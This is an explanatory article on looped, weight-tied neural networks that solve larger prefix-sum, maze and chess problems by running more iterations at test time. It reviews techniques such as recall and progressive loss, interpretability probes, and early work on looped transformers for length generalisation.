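# Weight-tied looped networks that solve longer problems by running more iterations at test time

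## Recurrences, looped networks and the tasks that test them

A looped network is a neural network that repeatedly feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, using the same parameters each time. (A layer is one stage of computation, and its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training.) Reusing the parameters is called weight tying, and each pass through the block is called an iteration. Most deep networks instead pass an input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own parameters. The user of a looped network can choose to run more iterations after training than during it, and so spend more computation on a harder problem without adding parameters.

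Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, count the Universal Transformer of 2019 among the early looped networks. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, uses an operation called attention to let each position in a sequence draw on other positions. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained looped networks on small problems and found that they solved larger ones when they ran for more iterations.

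One simple explanation for that finding is that the network has learned one step of an algorithm, and running more iterations carries out more steps. Testing this requires problems whose correct steps an experimenter can write down in advance, and recurrences are the simplest such problems.

### One recurrence, computed three ways

A recurrence is a rule that computes each value from the one before it and the next input. It can be written s_k = f(s_(k-1), x_k), where x_k is the k-th input, s_k is the running value after it, and f is the same rule throughout. For example, today's bank balance is yesterday's plus today's transaction. One application of f is a step. When the running value has only finitely many possibilities, the recurrence describes a finite-state machine. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that such machines cover every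 algorithm with bounded memory, so the small tasks below share a general form.

Prefix parity is about the simplest useful case. The input is a string of bits, and the answer at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The running value starts at 0, and the rule f flips it if the next bit is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

A serial computation on the string 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 processes one bit at a time. The running value starts at 0, and each 1 flips it while each 0 leaves it unchanged. Recording the value after every bit gives the answer, 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a string of n bits takes n steps.

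A parallel scan finishes in three rounds. In each round, every position flips its value if the value a certain distance to its left is 1. This distance, or offset, is 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Positions with nothing that far to their left keep their values, and all positions update at once.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
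| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After round one (offset 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round two (offset 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round three (offset 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With eight bits, position 8 holds the parity of bits 7 and 8 after round one, and of bits 5 to 8 after round two. By then position 4 holds the parity of bits 1 to 4, so the third and last round combines the two to get the parity of the whole string. Doubling the length of the string adds one round, so 16 bits take four rounds and 512 bits take nine. The scan takes fewer rounds than a serial pass takes steps, but it performs more operations in total. On these eight bits it performs 17 combinations, against eight serial steps.

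The regrouping is legitimate because parity is associative, meaning that it comes out the same wherever one puts the brackets. Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, note that a scan over an associative operation gives exactly the same result as a left-to-right loop, and that without associativity the results may differ. The rule f of an arbitrary recurrence need not be associative, but a scan can still work if it combines instructions instead of values. For parity, a 0 means "leave" and a 1 means "flip", and two flips combine into a leave. Following one instruction and then another is always associative, whatever the instructions are. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. This requires more width,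 because each position must carry a small table of where every possible state would end up.

A third way to compute parity is a shortcut of constant depth. Count the ones up to each position, which gives 1 1 1 2 2 3 3 4, and check whether each count is odd. No running value passes from one position to the next, and the number of stages stays the same however long the string is. In Liu and colleagues' construction, a single transformer layer is enough. Attention does the counting for all positions in parallel, and the small network that follows it takes the remainder after division by two. Liu and colleagues also call the scan a shortcut, but here the word refers only to constant-depth methods. Such shortcuts exist for a wide class of finite-state machines, but not for all of them unless two classes of circuits that theorists believe to be different are the same.

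The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found in trained transformers also generalised poorly to sequence lengths outside the training data. This could happen with the counting method because a string of 40 bits can contain 35 ones, and a network trained on strings of 20 bits has never had to classify a count of 35 as odd or even.

The serial solution, the scan and the shortcut produce identical outputs on strings of the training length, so accuracy at that length cannot distinguish them. They differ in what the computation needs as strings get longer and in which partial results it produces.

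### The looped network

A looped network has an encoder, a shared block F and an output layer. The encoder turns the input into a list of vectors e, one for each bit, word or pixel. The block then repeatedly updates an internal state h of the same shape. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write this update as h(t+1) = F(h(t), e) in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*. After the chosen number of iterations, the output layer converts the state into an answer. F can be applied any number of times because its output has the same shape as the state it takes as input.

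Designs differ in the loop's initial state and in how often e enters the loop. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies two networks. One starts from a state of all zeros and receives e at every iteration, which is called recall or input injection. The other starts from e and never receives it again. The looped block may be a few transformer layers or a few convolutional layers, in which each position computes from its near neighbours. The type of layer matters for the solutions above. Attention can fetch a value from four positions away as easily as from the next one, so it can perform a scan with growing offsets. In a convolutional block, information can travel only a limited distance per iteration.

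During training, the network usually runs for a set number of iterations. The learning procedure compares the final answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the iterations to adjust the block's parameters. Since every iteration uses the same parameters, each adjustment changes every iteration. In many of the experiments, the training data include no targets for the network's intermediate states.

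The word "recurrent" causes some confusion here because it also describes an older, more familiar kind of network. An ordinary recurrent network reads one input token per update, h_k = g(h_(k-1), x_k), where k is a position in the input. It therefore makes exactly eight updates on an eight-bit string. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) stress in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that this ties the amount of computation to the input's length, so it cannot adapt to the input's difficulty. A looped network iterates over depth instead, with the whole string available from the first iteration, and can run for three iterations or three hundred.

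The wiring of an ordinary recurrent network also forces it to compute parity serially, whereas a looped network updates all positions at once in each iteration, so its wiring imposes no such order. Liang and colleagues therefore count the steps the task requires separately from the iterations the network runs, and the two counts need not advance together.

The other natural comparison is with a stack of untied layers, which applies the same number of layers but gives each one its own parameters. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares a four-layer block run eight times (3.22 million parameters) to a stack of 32 distinct layers (25.72 million). The stack can express far more functions, but it cannot run for more than 32 layers, and nothing in its design makes layer 20 repeat what layer 4 has learned to do.

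Researchers compare the two kinds of network by effective depth, the total number of layers applied, counting every iteration. The prefix-sum networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues have one encoder layer, a looped four-layer block and three output layers. Their effective depth is 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 with 10 iterations and 68 with 16, using the same eight distinct layers. Huginn, a looped language model, also has eight distinct layers: two before the loop, four inside it and two after. In the configuration that *LoopCD* (2026) describes, the loop runs 32 times, for an effective depth of 132.

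Le and colleagues count only the layers inside the loop towards effective depth, which would give the first of these networks a depth of 40 instead of 44. Two networks with the same effective depth apply the same number of layers in sequence, but they can have different numbers of parameters and may take different amounts of time to run.

### Tasks with known intermediate values

Steps are hard to identify in ordinary text because nobody can say what the correct internal value would be halfway through a sentence, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

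In the prefix-sum task, a network solves the parity problem above. The task is convenient because the network must answer at every position, so the required output includes every intermediate value of the recurrence. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 random strings, trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on longer ones. Researchers in this area often score by exact match, so an output with one wrong bit counts as a failure.

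Each maze is a small image with coloured squares marking the two ends of the route. The network must mark every pixel on the shortest path and no others. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 9 × 9 mazes and tested on 13 × 13. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that generates such mazes by moving through a grid at random, removing the wall whenever it enters an unvisited cell and backtracking when it can reach no new cell. Larger mazes need more computation, so mazes are a good test of extrapolation, which means solving instances larger than any in training. They are less useful for testing which steps a network takes, because one can solve a maze by spreading outwards from the start or by filling in dead ends until only the route remains, and these methods pass through quite different intermediate states.

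Walks remove that ambiguity. In the task that Sesodia and colleagues use, the input lists in shuffled order the links of a closed ring of 16 numbered nodes, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. Each hop is one step of the recurrence and looks up where the current node leads. In their example, a four-hop walk from node 3 visits 11, 6 and 2 before ending at 9. The network has to report only the 9, but any walk that follows the links forward passes through 11, 6 and 2, so an experimenter can search the network's internal state for them.

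Even this task allows a shortcut, because on a ring of 16 nodes, 15 hops forward and one hop backward lead to the same node, so no query needs more than eight hops. Sesodia and colleagues therefore check the direction of travel and repeat part of the experiment on a ring of 32. A walk can also be computed with a version of the scan. Composing the list of links with itself gives a list of two-hop jumps, and composing that list with itself gives four-hop jumps.

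A walk can follow links of several kinds. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in which named relations connect entities. For example, "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" takes one hop to John Lennon and a second to Yoko Ono. In their main experiments the entities are invented, and one of the graphs has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and about 40,000 facts. None of these facts appears in the question, so the network must retrieve them from its parameters. Weight tying helps with this. If an untied stack has stored Lennon's marriage to Ono only in its early layers, it cannot use that fact for the second hop, because the computation has already passed those layers. A looped network runs the same layers again, so the fact is still available for the second hop.

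The last family generalises parity in another direction. A group is a set of elements with an associative operation that combines any two of them into an element of the set. One element changes nothing, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. The reorderings of a row of objects form a group. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) works through an example that starts with the row A B C D E. Swapping the first and fourth objects gives D B C A E, and then moving the third object to the end gives D B A E C. Doing the same two reorderings in the opposite order gives E B D A C. The task is to report, after each new element, the running product, which is the combination of all the elements so far.

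Parity is the case with two elements, "leave" and "flip". Zhang and colleagues also test addition modulo 60, the 24 reorderings of four objects, the 120 reorderings of five, and a 60-element subset of those 120 that forms a group by itself. They chose these groups to vary which solutions are possible while keeping the form of the task the same. Constant-depth shortcuts exist for the first two, but theorists expect none for the two built on five objects. Larger groups also make it harder to be right by luck. With 60 elements, a blind guess is right one time in sixty, whereas in the parity table above, positions 6 and 7 already hold the right bits by accident after round one.

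Some tasks go beyond groups. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the network the full transition table of a random finite-state machine along with its inputs. Liang and colleagues include an arithmetic rule in which each step multiplies the running value by the next input, adds one, and takes the remainder.

### Reading and altering the internal state

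Knowing the correct intermediate values is useful only if there is some way to look for them. Three tools do most of this work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that experimenters train to read a known value, such as the node after the third hop, from the network's internal state without changing the network. If the probe works on examples it did not train on, the value is present in a form that is easy to extract. A probe can also pick up patterns unrelated to the network's computation, so Sesodia and colleagues train a control probe on shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. They treat a node as readable once the difference reaches 0.5. This does not show that later iterations use the information.

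The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate state, so it needs no extra training. At the end of an iteration in a looped network, the result is the answer the network would give if the loop stopped there. An unintelligible result is harder to interpret, because the state may hold a value in a format that the output layer cannot decode. In the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, for example, the logit lens produces nothing intelligible before layer 21, but the trained variant introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) produces intelligible output from earlier layers.

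Activation patching tests whether part of a network's internal state causes its answers. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and lets the altered run finish. If a network carries the running parity from left to right, the value it carries after position 4 of the string above is 0. The experimenter can replace the state that carries this value, just before position 5 uses it, with the corresponding state from a string whose first four bits contain an odd number of ones. The last four answers should then change from 0 1 1 0 to 1 0 0 1, although the last four input bits are the same. In a network that counts ones directly from the input, the same replacement should not change those answers. Patching is more informative on these tasks than damaging a state and measuring the drop in accuracy, because the predicted answers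 are exact.

Li and colleagues worked out what probes should find at each layer of a transformer that tracks a running product, depending on which kind of solution it uses. The number of positions with a readable answer should grow by a constant amount per layer under the serial method and double under a scan. With a constant-depth shortcut, all the answers should appear after a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length. The same reasoning applies to iterations of a looped network. In the eight-bit example, two serial steps settle two positions and two rounds of the scan settle four.

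A fixed point is a state that the block maps to itself, F(h, e) = h, so further iterations don't change it. Bansal and colleagues called it overthinking when these networks lose a correct or better answer by running for too many iterations.

Several accounts of the loop could explain why accuracy rises with more iterations. Each iteration might settle one or more further positions, or it might improve a rough guess at all positions together. The block might also behave like a deep stack of layers with fewer parameters, where no particular step belongs to any particular iteration. A rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the network is executing further steps of the recurrence. The accounts have different implications for performance on longer inputs and for how far the loop can be trusted beyond the lengths it trained on.

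## Convolutional networks that solve larger problems by iterating longer

The practice of running a loop for longer to solve larger problems grew out of experiments on small convolutional networks. An earlier network, published by Selsam and colleagues in 2018, solved larger logical constraint problems when its parts exchanged more rounds of messages, but its design suited only one kind of problem. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues looped an ordinary block of image-recognition layers and tested it on three unrelated tasks.

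The three tasks were prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles. The puzzles came from the website Lichess, and each is a mid-game position with a single best move. The network must mark the squares where that move starts and ends. Lichess rates a puzzle's difficulty from the results of people who attempt it. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that. These test puzzles are harder but not larger, because a chessboard always has 64 squares. A higher rating also may not mean that a puzzle needs more computation.

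For comparison, they trained untied networks with the same layers in the same order. Both kinds have only convolutional layers, so they accept inputs of any size. A network trained on 32-bit strings can run unchanged on 40-bit strings.

### Gains from extra iterations

On new strings of the training length, 32 bits, both kinds of network were more than 99% accurate. On 40-bit strings, looped networks that ran for the same number of iterations as in training did little better than untied ones:

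| Iterations (effective depth) | 9 (40 layers) | 10 (44 layers) | 11 (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Untied | 22% | 25% | 23% |

Weight tying alone therefore gave only a small advantage. Running more iterations than in training helped much more, and networks trained with 10 iterations solved more than 90% of the longer strings when they could run for up to 16. Adding layers to the untied networks did not have the same effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained untied networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers, and the best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, neither of which came from the 528-layer network.

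Looped networks also solved more of the larger mazes when they ran for more iterations. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes when they ran for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when they ran for 25.

In chess, the extra iterations helped very little. *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023), a dissertation that reprints these experiments, shows results between 74.1% and 74.9% for 20 to 24 iterations. The untied networks stayed below 70%, so most of the looped network's lead comes from weight tying.

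Two choices affect how to read these results. Training on prefix sums was unstable, so Schwarzschild and colleagues kept only the networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training data. They also took each answer from the iteration where the network was most confident, not necessarily the last. This rule is fair because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it can hide failures. A network that finds the right answer at iteration 12 and loses it by iteration 16 may still be scored as correct.

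Smaller problems needed fewer iterations. Networks trained on 44-bit strings with 10 iterations solved every 16-bit test string after four. On problems of the training size, extra iterations lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point.

### How far information can travel in one iteration

The layers in the prefix-sum networks have kernels three entries wide, so a position's new value depends only on its own previous value and those of its two immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves at most one position per layer, or four positions per iteration, because the block has four layers. The encoder adds one position and the three output layers add three. After t iterations, an output's receptive field, the range of inputs that can affect it, extends 4t + 4 positions in each direction.

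The last answer for an n-bit string depends on the first bit, which is n − 1 positions away. The network therefore needs enough iterations t that 4t + 4 ≥ n − 1.

| String length | 16 | 32 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest iterations that connect the first bit to the last answer | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 127 |

With fewer iterations, the network cannot predict the last answer better than chance, because the bits are random and those outside the receptive field are as likely to contain an odd number of ones as an even number. For the same reason, no answer beyond position 4t + 5 can beat chance after t iterations. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions, called the frontier, can therefore advance by at most four positions per iteration.

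This limit applies to any method the network might learn, including the parallel scan. On a 512-bit string, the distances over which a scan combines values add up to 511. Attention can cover each of these distances in one step, but in these convolutional networks a value has to pass through every position in between. The scan therefore needs about as many iterations as a serial pass, and that number grows in proportion to the length of the string.

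The networks' outputs are consistent with this. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a network on 32-bit strings with 10 iterations, then plotted its output after each of 11 iterations on a 40-bit string. The first bits settled first, and the last ones settled only in the final iteration. They compared this to a simple algorithm that goes through the string from left to right, but the order is weak evidence for that algorithm because the receptive field limits any method in the same way. The speed is more informative, since 11 iterations is only two more than the minimum for 40 bits, which means information crossed the string at close to the fastest possible rate. For the networks trained on 44-bit strings, the 10 iterations they used were the minimum.

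Extra iterations also enlarge the receptive field, so each output can draw on more of the input. Solving a longer string requires a large enough receptive field, but that alone does not explain the improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with the 68-layer untied networks, which have the same receptive field as a looped network at 16 iterations, and found that they still did poorly on longer strings. The looped networks themselves reached only 25% accuracy on 40-bit strings at nine iterations, even though nine iterations are enough to cover the whole string.

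They also tested dilated kernels, which take their three entries from positions further apart, enlarging the receptive field without adding layers. On mazes, looped networks with dilated kernels and an effective depth of 36 solved 50.5% of the larger test set, compared with 26.5% for untied networks. On prefix sums, networks could fit the training strings with fewer layers than the strings had bits only when the kernels were dilated, which is further evidence that distance had determined how many layers were needed.

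The route through a maze can be much longer than the distance across the image. In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), each maze cell is two pixels wide and the image has a three-pixel border, so a 13 × 13 maze is 32 pixels across. Six iterations of the block are enough to connect opposite corners of the maze, excluding the border. But a winding route can in principle pass through 97 cells, or 194 pixels, while 20 iterations carry information at most 80 pixels. A network that spreads information along the corridors may therefore need more iterations long after its receptive field covers the whole image.

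An earlier experiment in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* supports this distinction. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained and tested networks on mazes of the same size, and accuracy kept rising after the receptive field covered the maze. Looped and untied networks of equal depth did almost equally well. With dilated kernels and an effective depth of 20, for example, looped networks solved 95.2% of small mazes and untied networks solved 95.0%. The two kinds of network differ greatly only when the test problems are larger than the training problems and the loop can run for longer.

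### Losing a correct answer

The 2021 experiments also gave an early sign that extra iterations can undo a correct answer. One maze network was trained with six iterations. By iteration four, its output showed two routes leading from the red square. The network then narrowed these down, and its output matched the solution exactly at iterations seven and eight. At iteration nine, a few pixels flipped and the answer was wrong again.

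Bansal and colleagues ran looped networks for much longer and found that this problem became severe. They first strengthened the 2021 networks by training them with more iterations (30 instead of 10 for prefix sums) and widening the prefix-sum networks from 120 to 400 channels per layer. (A channel is one of the numbers that a layer stores at each position.) Accuracy peaked at 94.6% after 42 iterations on 48-bit strings and at 85.6% after 40 iterations on 13 × 13 mazes. It then fell sharply as the networks kept running, up to about 200 iterations for the strings and 100 for the mazes, and some networks stopped solving these problems altogether.

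The networks also lost correct answers on 24-bit strings, which are shorter than the 32-bit training strings, so the difficulty of the problem cannot be the whole cause. A network that had already solved an easy problem could lose the answer because the loop kept running.

The method is limited in practice when a network deteriorates after 40 or 50 iterations. A 512-bit string needs at least 127 iterations in the original design, and by then the network has lost any partial solution it had computed. Choosing the output from the most confident iteration helped only marginally.

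### Recall and the progressive loss

The 2021 networks received the input only once, through the encoder. After that, their only record of the problem was the internal state, which the block rewrote at every iteration. Bansal and colleagues suspected that small distortions accumulated over many iterations until the state had effectively lost the information about the problem.

Their first change, recall, concatenates the original input to the internal state along the channel dimension at each iteration. An additional convolutional layer then converts the result back to the shape of the state before the usual four-layer block, so each iteration now has five layers. Distortions can still enter the state, but the network always has an intact copy of the input to repair them from.

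Their second change was to the training procedure. Ordinary training always scores the network after the same number of iterations, say 30. The network could therefore learn a sequence of operations that works only if it stops at exactly that point. The new procedure, called progressive loss, makes the starting and stopping points unpredictable. With a maximum of m = 30 iterations, each training update works as follows:

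1. Choose a random number n between 0 and 29, then a random number k between 1 and 30 − n. Suppose that n is 12 and k is 7.
2. Run the block for 12 iterations without tracking gradients, the quantities that determine how to adjust the parameters.
3. Treat the resulting state as a new starting point. Run seven more iterations and compare the answer with the correct one.
4. Separately, run the network for all 30 iterations from the beginning and compare that answer with the correct one too.
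5. Combine the two errors, giving the first a weight of α and the second a weight of 1 − α, and adjust the parameters.

In this example, the error after iteration 19 affects the parameters only through the last seven iterations. The network cannot reduce that error by changing how it reached the state at iteration 12, so it has to learn to improve whatever state it is given, which may be half-solved or contain mistakes. The random numbers also make it difficult for the network to learn an operation that happens only on a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

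The best value of α varied widely between tasks. Bansal and colleagues used 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for prefix sums. A value of 1 removes the full 30-iteration run from the loss. They chose these values by testing several on each task, so α needs to be tuned for each task.

### Results on much larger problems

Bansal and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. They trained every network on 32-bit strings or 9 × 9 mazes. The table gives the average peak accuracy, with the iteration at which it occurred in brackets.

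| Network | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 94.6% (42) | 0% | 85.6% (40) | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 97.7% (27) | 11.3% (171) | 86.1% (38) | 0% |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 99.97% (46) | 96.2% (466) | 99.9% (94) | 82.7% (999) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 99.96% (26) | 97.1% (237) | 99.9% (70) | 97.3% (984) |
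| Untied layers | 27.2% | 0% | 38.2% | 0% |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. No network without it solved a 59 × 59 maze, and few solved any 512-bit strings. Accuracy on strings and mazes also levelled off at high iteration counts instead of falling when networks had recall, so the user can run many iterations without finding the best stopping point.

The effect of progressive loss depends on the task. On 512-bit strings it barely changed the final accuracy but roughly halved the number of iterations. This may be because ordinary loss gives a network 30 iterations to solve a 32-bit string and doesn't reward finishing sooner, so the network can advance at about one bit per iteration. At that rate a 512-bit string would take 480 iterations, and accuracy actually peaked at 466. Progressive loss often scores the network earlier, after about 23 iterations on average, which rewards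 faster progress. Networks trained with it took 237 iterations, or about two bits per iteration, which is still well below the maximum that the kernels allow.

On 59 × 59 mazes, progressive loss raised average accuracy from 83% to 97%. It also made the results much more consistent, reducing the reported uncertainty from 15 percentage points to less than one.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the random starting point matters. When they always set n to 0, accuracy on 512-bit strings was 90.3 ± 6.0%, against 97.1 ± 1.9% with a random n. This is only modest evidence that starting from partly solved states helps. In another trial, they used a loss that penalised late solutions more heavily, but this did not reproduce the benefit of progressive loss. Networks trained this way solved 72% of 512-bit strings, and they solved 94% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

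These averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training data, which removed 6 out of 20 prefix-sum networks with progressive loss and no recall, and one in five maze networks with recall. The averages therefore measure how well a network extrapolates once training has succeeded, not how often training succeeds.

Bansal and colleagues then tested larger mazes, up to the limits of their hardware. Their networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, using 2,000 iterations. A maze counted as solved only if every pixel was correct, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. None had more than seven. The paper also shows one solved maze of size 801 × 801. The number of iterations used is given as 10,000 in the caption and 20,000 in the main text. Only 20,000 fits the stated depth of 100,004 layers, since each iteration has five layers and four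 more are outside the loop. The network had trained with at most 30 iterations.

The results for chess were again different. On puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, peak accuracy was 82.7% with both changes, 82.3% with progressive loss alone and 82.1% with recall alone. Combining the changes mainly improved stability. All the other looped networks, including those with recall alone, became much less accurate after about 70 iterations, so recall does not prevent overthinking in every task. On much harder puzzles, accuracy appeared to plateau even with more iterations.

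*[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, an independent replication, reproduced the accuracy results using the released code. Zhou and colleagues later ran a released maze network with recall on 32 mazes of each size for 120 iterations. Larger mazes took more iterations. A pixel's answer last changed at iteration 6.2 on average in 9 × 9 mazes and at iteration 19.7 in 33 × 33 mazes. The network solved all 32 of the 9 × 9 mazes by iteration 25 and kept them solved until iteration 120. These results come from a single network.

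Going from 32 to 512 bits has since become a standard test, and *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies it to attention-based networks.

### Interfering with the loop

If a network with recall can rebuild its state from the input, it should recover from damage to that state. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13 × 13 mazes in three ways. They added random noise to the state after the first iteration, replaced the state with zeros, or replaced it with the state the network had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze. The table shows the average number of iterations to a solution, with peak accuracy in brackets.

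| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 27.7 (87%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) |
| No recall, progressive loss | 16.9 (95%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

The networks without recall were bound to fail the tests in the last two columns, because their internal state holds the only copy of the maze. Replacing that state with zeros erases the problem, and replacing it with another maze's state gives the network a different problem to solve. These failures are therefore no evidence about the method the network had learned. The noise test is more informative, because a network without recall could in principle have stored the maze in a way that survives some noise, but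 these networks did not.

The lower rows show that the networks with recall do not depend on a particular starting state. With progressive loss, recovering from zeros took about as long as solving the maze normally. Starting from another maze's solution took about seven more iterations than starting from the usual state, presumably because the network had to remove the wrong route as well as find the right one. Progressive loss also made recovery faster in all three tests, as expected, since it trains the network to continue from imperfect states.

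Bansal and colleagues also changed the problem while the loop was running. After 50 iterations on a maze, they moved the end point two steps closer to the start, and networks with recall corrected the route within a few iterations. The researchers also flipped one bit of a 48-bit string after the network had solved it. The network recovered, and the recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string. Flipping bit 5 changes the answers at positions 5 to 48, while flipping bit 45 changes only the last four, so the correction has to spread across fewer positions.

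The replication agreed with the original results except in these disturbance tests. The tests required new code, and the replication includes a separate analysis of them. The recovery times are therefore less certain than the accuracy results.

Bansal and colleagues measured how much the internal state changed from one iteration to the next. The changes shrank in networks with recall and grew out of control in networks without it. They concluded that the networks with recall appear to converge to a fixed point. Later work examines this claim more closely, and *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) constrains the block mathematically to guarantee convergence.

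### Several methods can produce the same outputs

These experiments show that looped convolutional networks can solve much larger problems by running longer, and that recall greatly improves their stability. Identifying the method they use is harder. Two simple rules for prefix sums illustrate this difficulty.

Under the first rule, each position repeatedly takes the current value of its left neighbour and flips it if its own input bit is 1. Position 1 has no left neighbour, so it uses 0. This is the recurrence for parity, applied at all positions at once. The rule requires recall or another way of keeping the input available.

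Under the second rule, each position keeps a running total and a copy of an input bit. It adds the copied bit to its total, keeping only whether the total is odd or even. All the copies then move one position to the right, and the process repeats. Each position thus collects the input bits to its left one at a time, without using any other position's running total.

If all the values start at 0, both rules give the same outputs after every round. After three rounds, for example, position 8 holds the parity of bits 6, 7 and 8 under either rule. The answers become correct from left to right. Plotting the outputs therefore cannot show whether a network passes a running value along the string or collects the input bits separately at each position.

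Damaging the state does distinguish them. The first rule corrects position 1 in the next round, position 2 in the round after that, and so on along the string. Under the second rule, a wrong total stays wrong, because the copied bits have already moved past and nothing recalculates the total. Bansal and colleagues found that prefix-sum networks with recall recovered from noise, zeros and flipped input bits. This favours something like the first rule, in which the network keeps recalculating its answers from neighbouring values and the input.

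The evidence is consistent with many mechanisms, though. An iteration contains several layers, so it could perform several steps of the recurrence, or combine a few neighbouring bits and then add the result to a running value. Bansal and colleagues damaged or replaced the whole state at once, but finding the running value would require more selective tests, such as probing for the parity at the frontier or patching that value alone.

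The outputs of the maze networks are somewhat more revealing. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, describes how its author trained one of Bansal and colleagues' networks on 9 × 9 mazes and then watched the network's output over 40 iterations on a 33 × 33 maze. The network seemed to begin by marking dead ends as off the route. The markings then spread back along the corridors, stopping at each junction until all but one of the connecting corridors had been marked, then continuing along the last one. The corridors left unmarked at the end formed the route.

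This method works because the mazes contain no loops, so exactly one path connects any two points. A network can therefore find the shortest path without comparing path lengths, and a perfect score on such mazes does not show that it can compare them. The post infers the method from pictures of the output for a single maze, but experimenters can test the inference. A network that only fills dead ends should fail when a maze contains a loop, because a loop has no dead end from which to start. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested Bansal and colleagues' network on mazes with loops and found that it failed, leaving the loops in its answers.

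## Training looped transformers to handle longer inputs

The convolutional networks needed more iterations for longer strings partly because information could travel only a few positions per iteration. Attention removes this limit. In most looped transformers trained on these tasks, each position can attend directly to every earlier position, so the last answer can depend on the first bit after a single iteration.

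Gains from extra iterations are easier to interpret in transformers because they cannot come from a larger receptive field. They are also less certain to occur, because nothing in the architecture makes the network work through the input in order. A looped transformer trained on 20-bit strings could count the ones in its first iteration and then keep the answer unchanged, run a parallel scan in five rounds, or process one bit per iteration. All three methods fit the training data, but only the last two would benefit from extra iterations on longer strings.

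How well a looped transformer handles longer inputs depends heavily on how many iterations it runs in training. One scheme ties this number to the length of the input, while the other sets it without regard to how many steps the problem needs.

Another obstacle is that transformers usually rely on positional embeddings, vectors that encode where each symbol is in the input. A network trained on 20 positions has never learned to use the embedding for position 35. Most of the experiments on longer inputs leave these embeddings out. The network can still infer the order of the symbols because each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

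### Tying the number of iterations to the length

Fan, Du and colleagues developed the first scheme in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024; conference version 2025). They first asked which tasks a transformer can solve by repeating one fixed operation, and used a small programming language to answer this.

RASP is a language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. Hattie Zhou and co-authors proposed a restricted version, RASP-L, in 2024. A RASP-L program turns one sequence into another of the same length. It can change each element separately or let each position gather values from earlier positions, as attention does. It can check which of two positions comes first and move to a neighbouring position, but it cannot do other arithmetic on position numbers. It has no loops or branches, so a fixed number of transformer layers can run the program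 at any input length.

Zhou and co-authors found that ordinary transformers tend to handle longer inputs on tasks that have a RASP-L program, such as counting and sorting. They tend to fail on tasks with no known RASP-L program, including parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

Fan and colleagues extended RASP-L by allowing one loop. A task is n-RASP-L if repeating a RASP-L program T(n) times solves it, where n is the input length. Other RASP-L programs may prepare the input before the loop and process the output after it.

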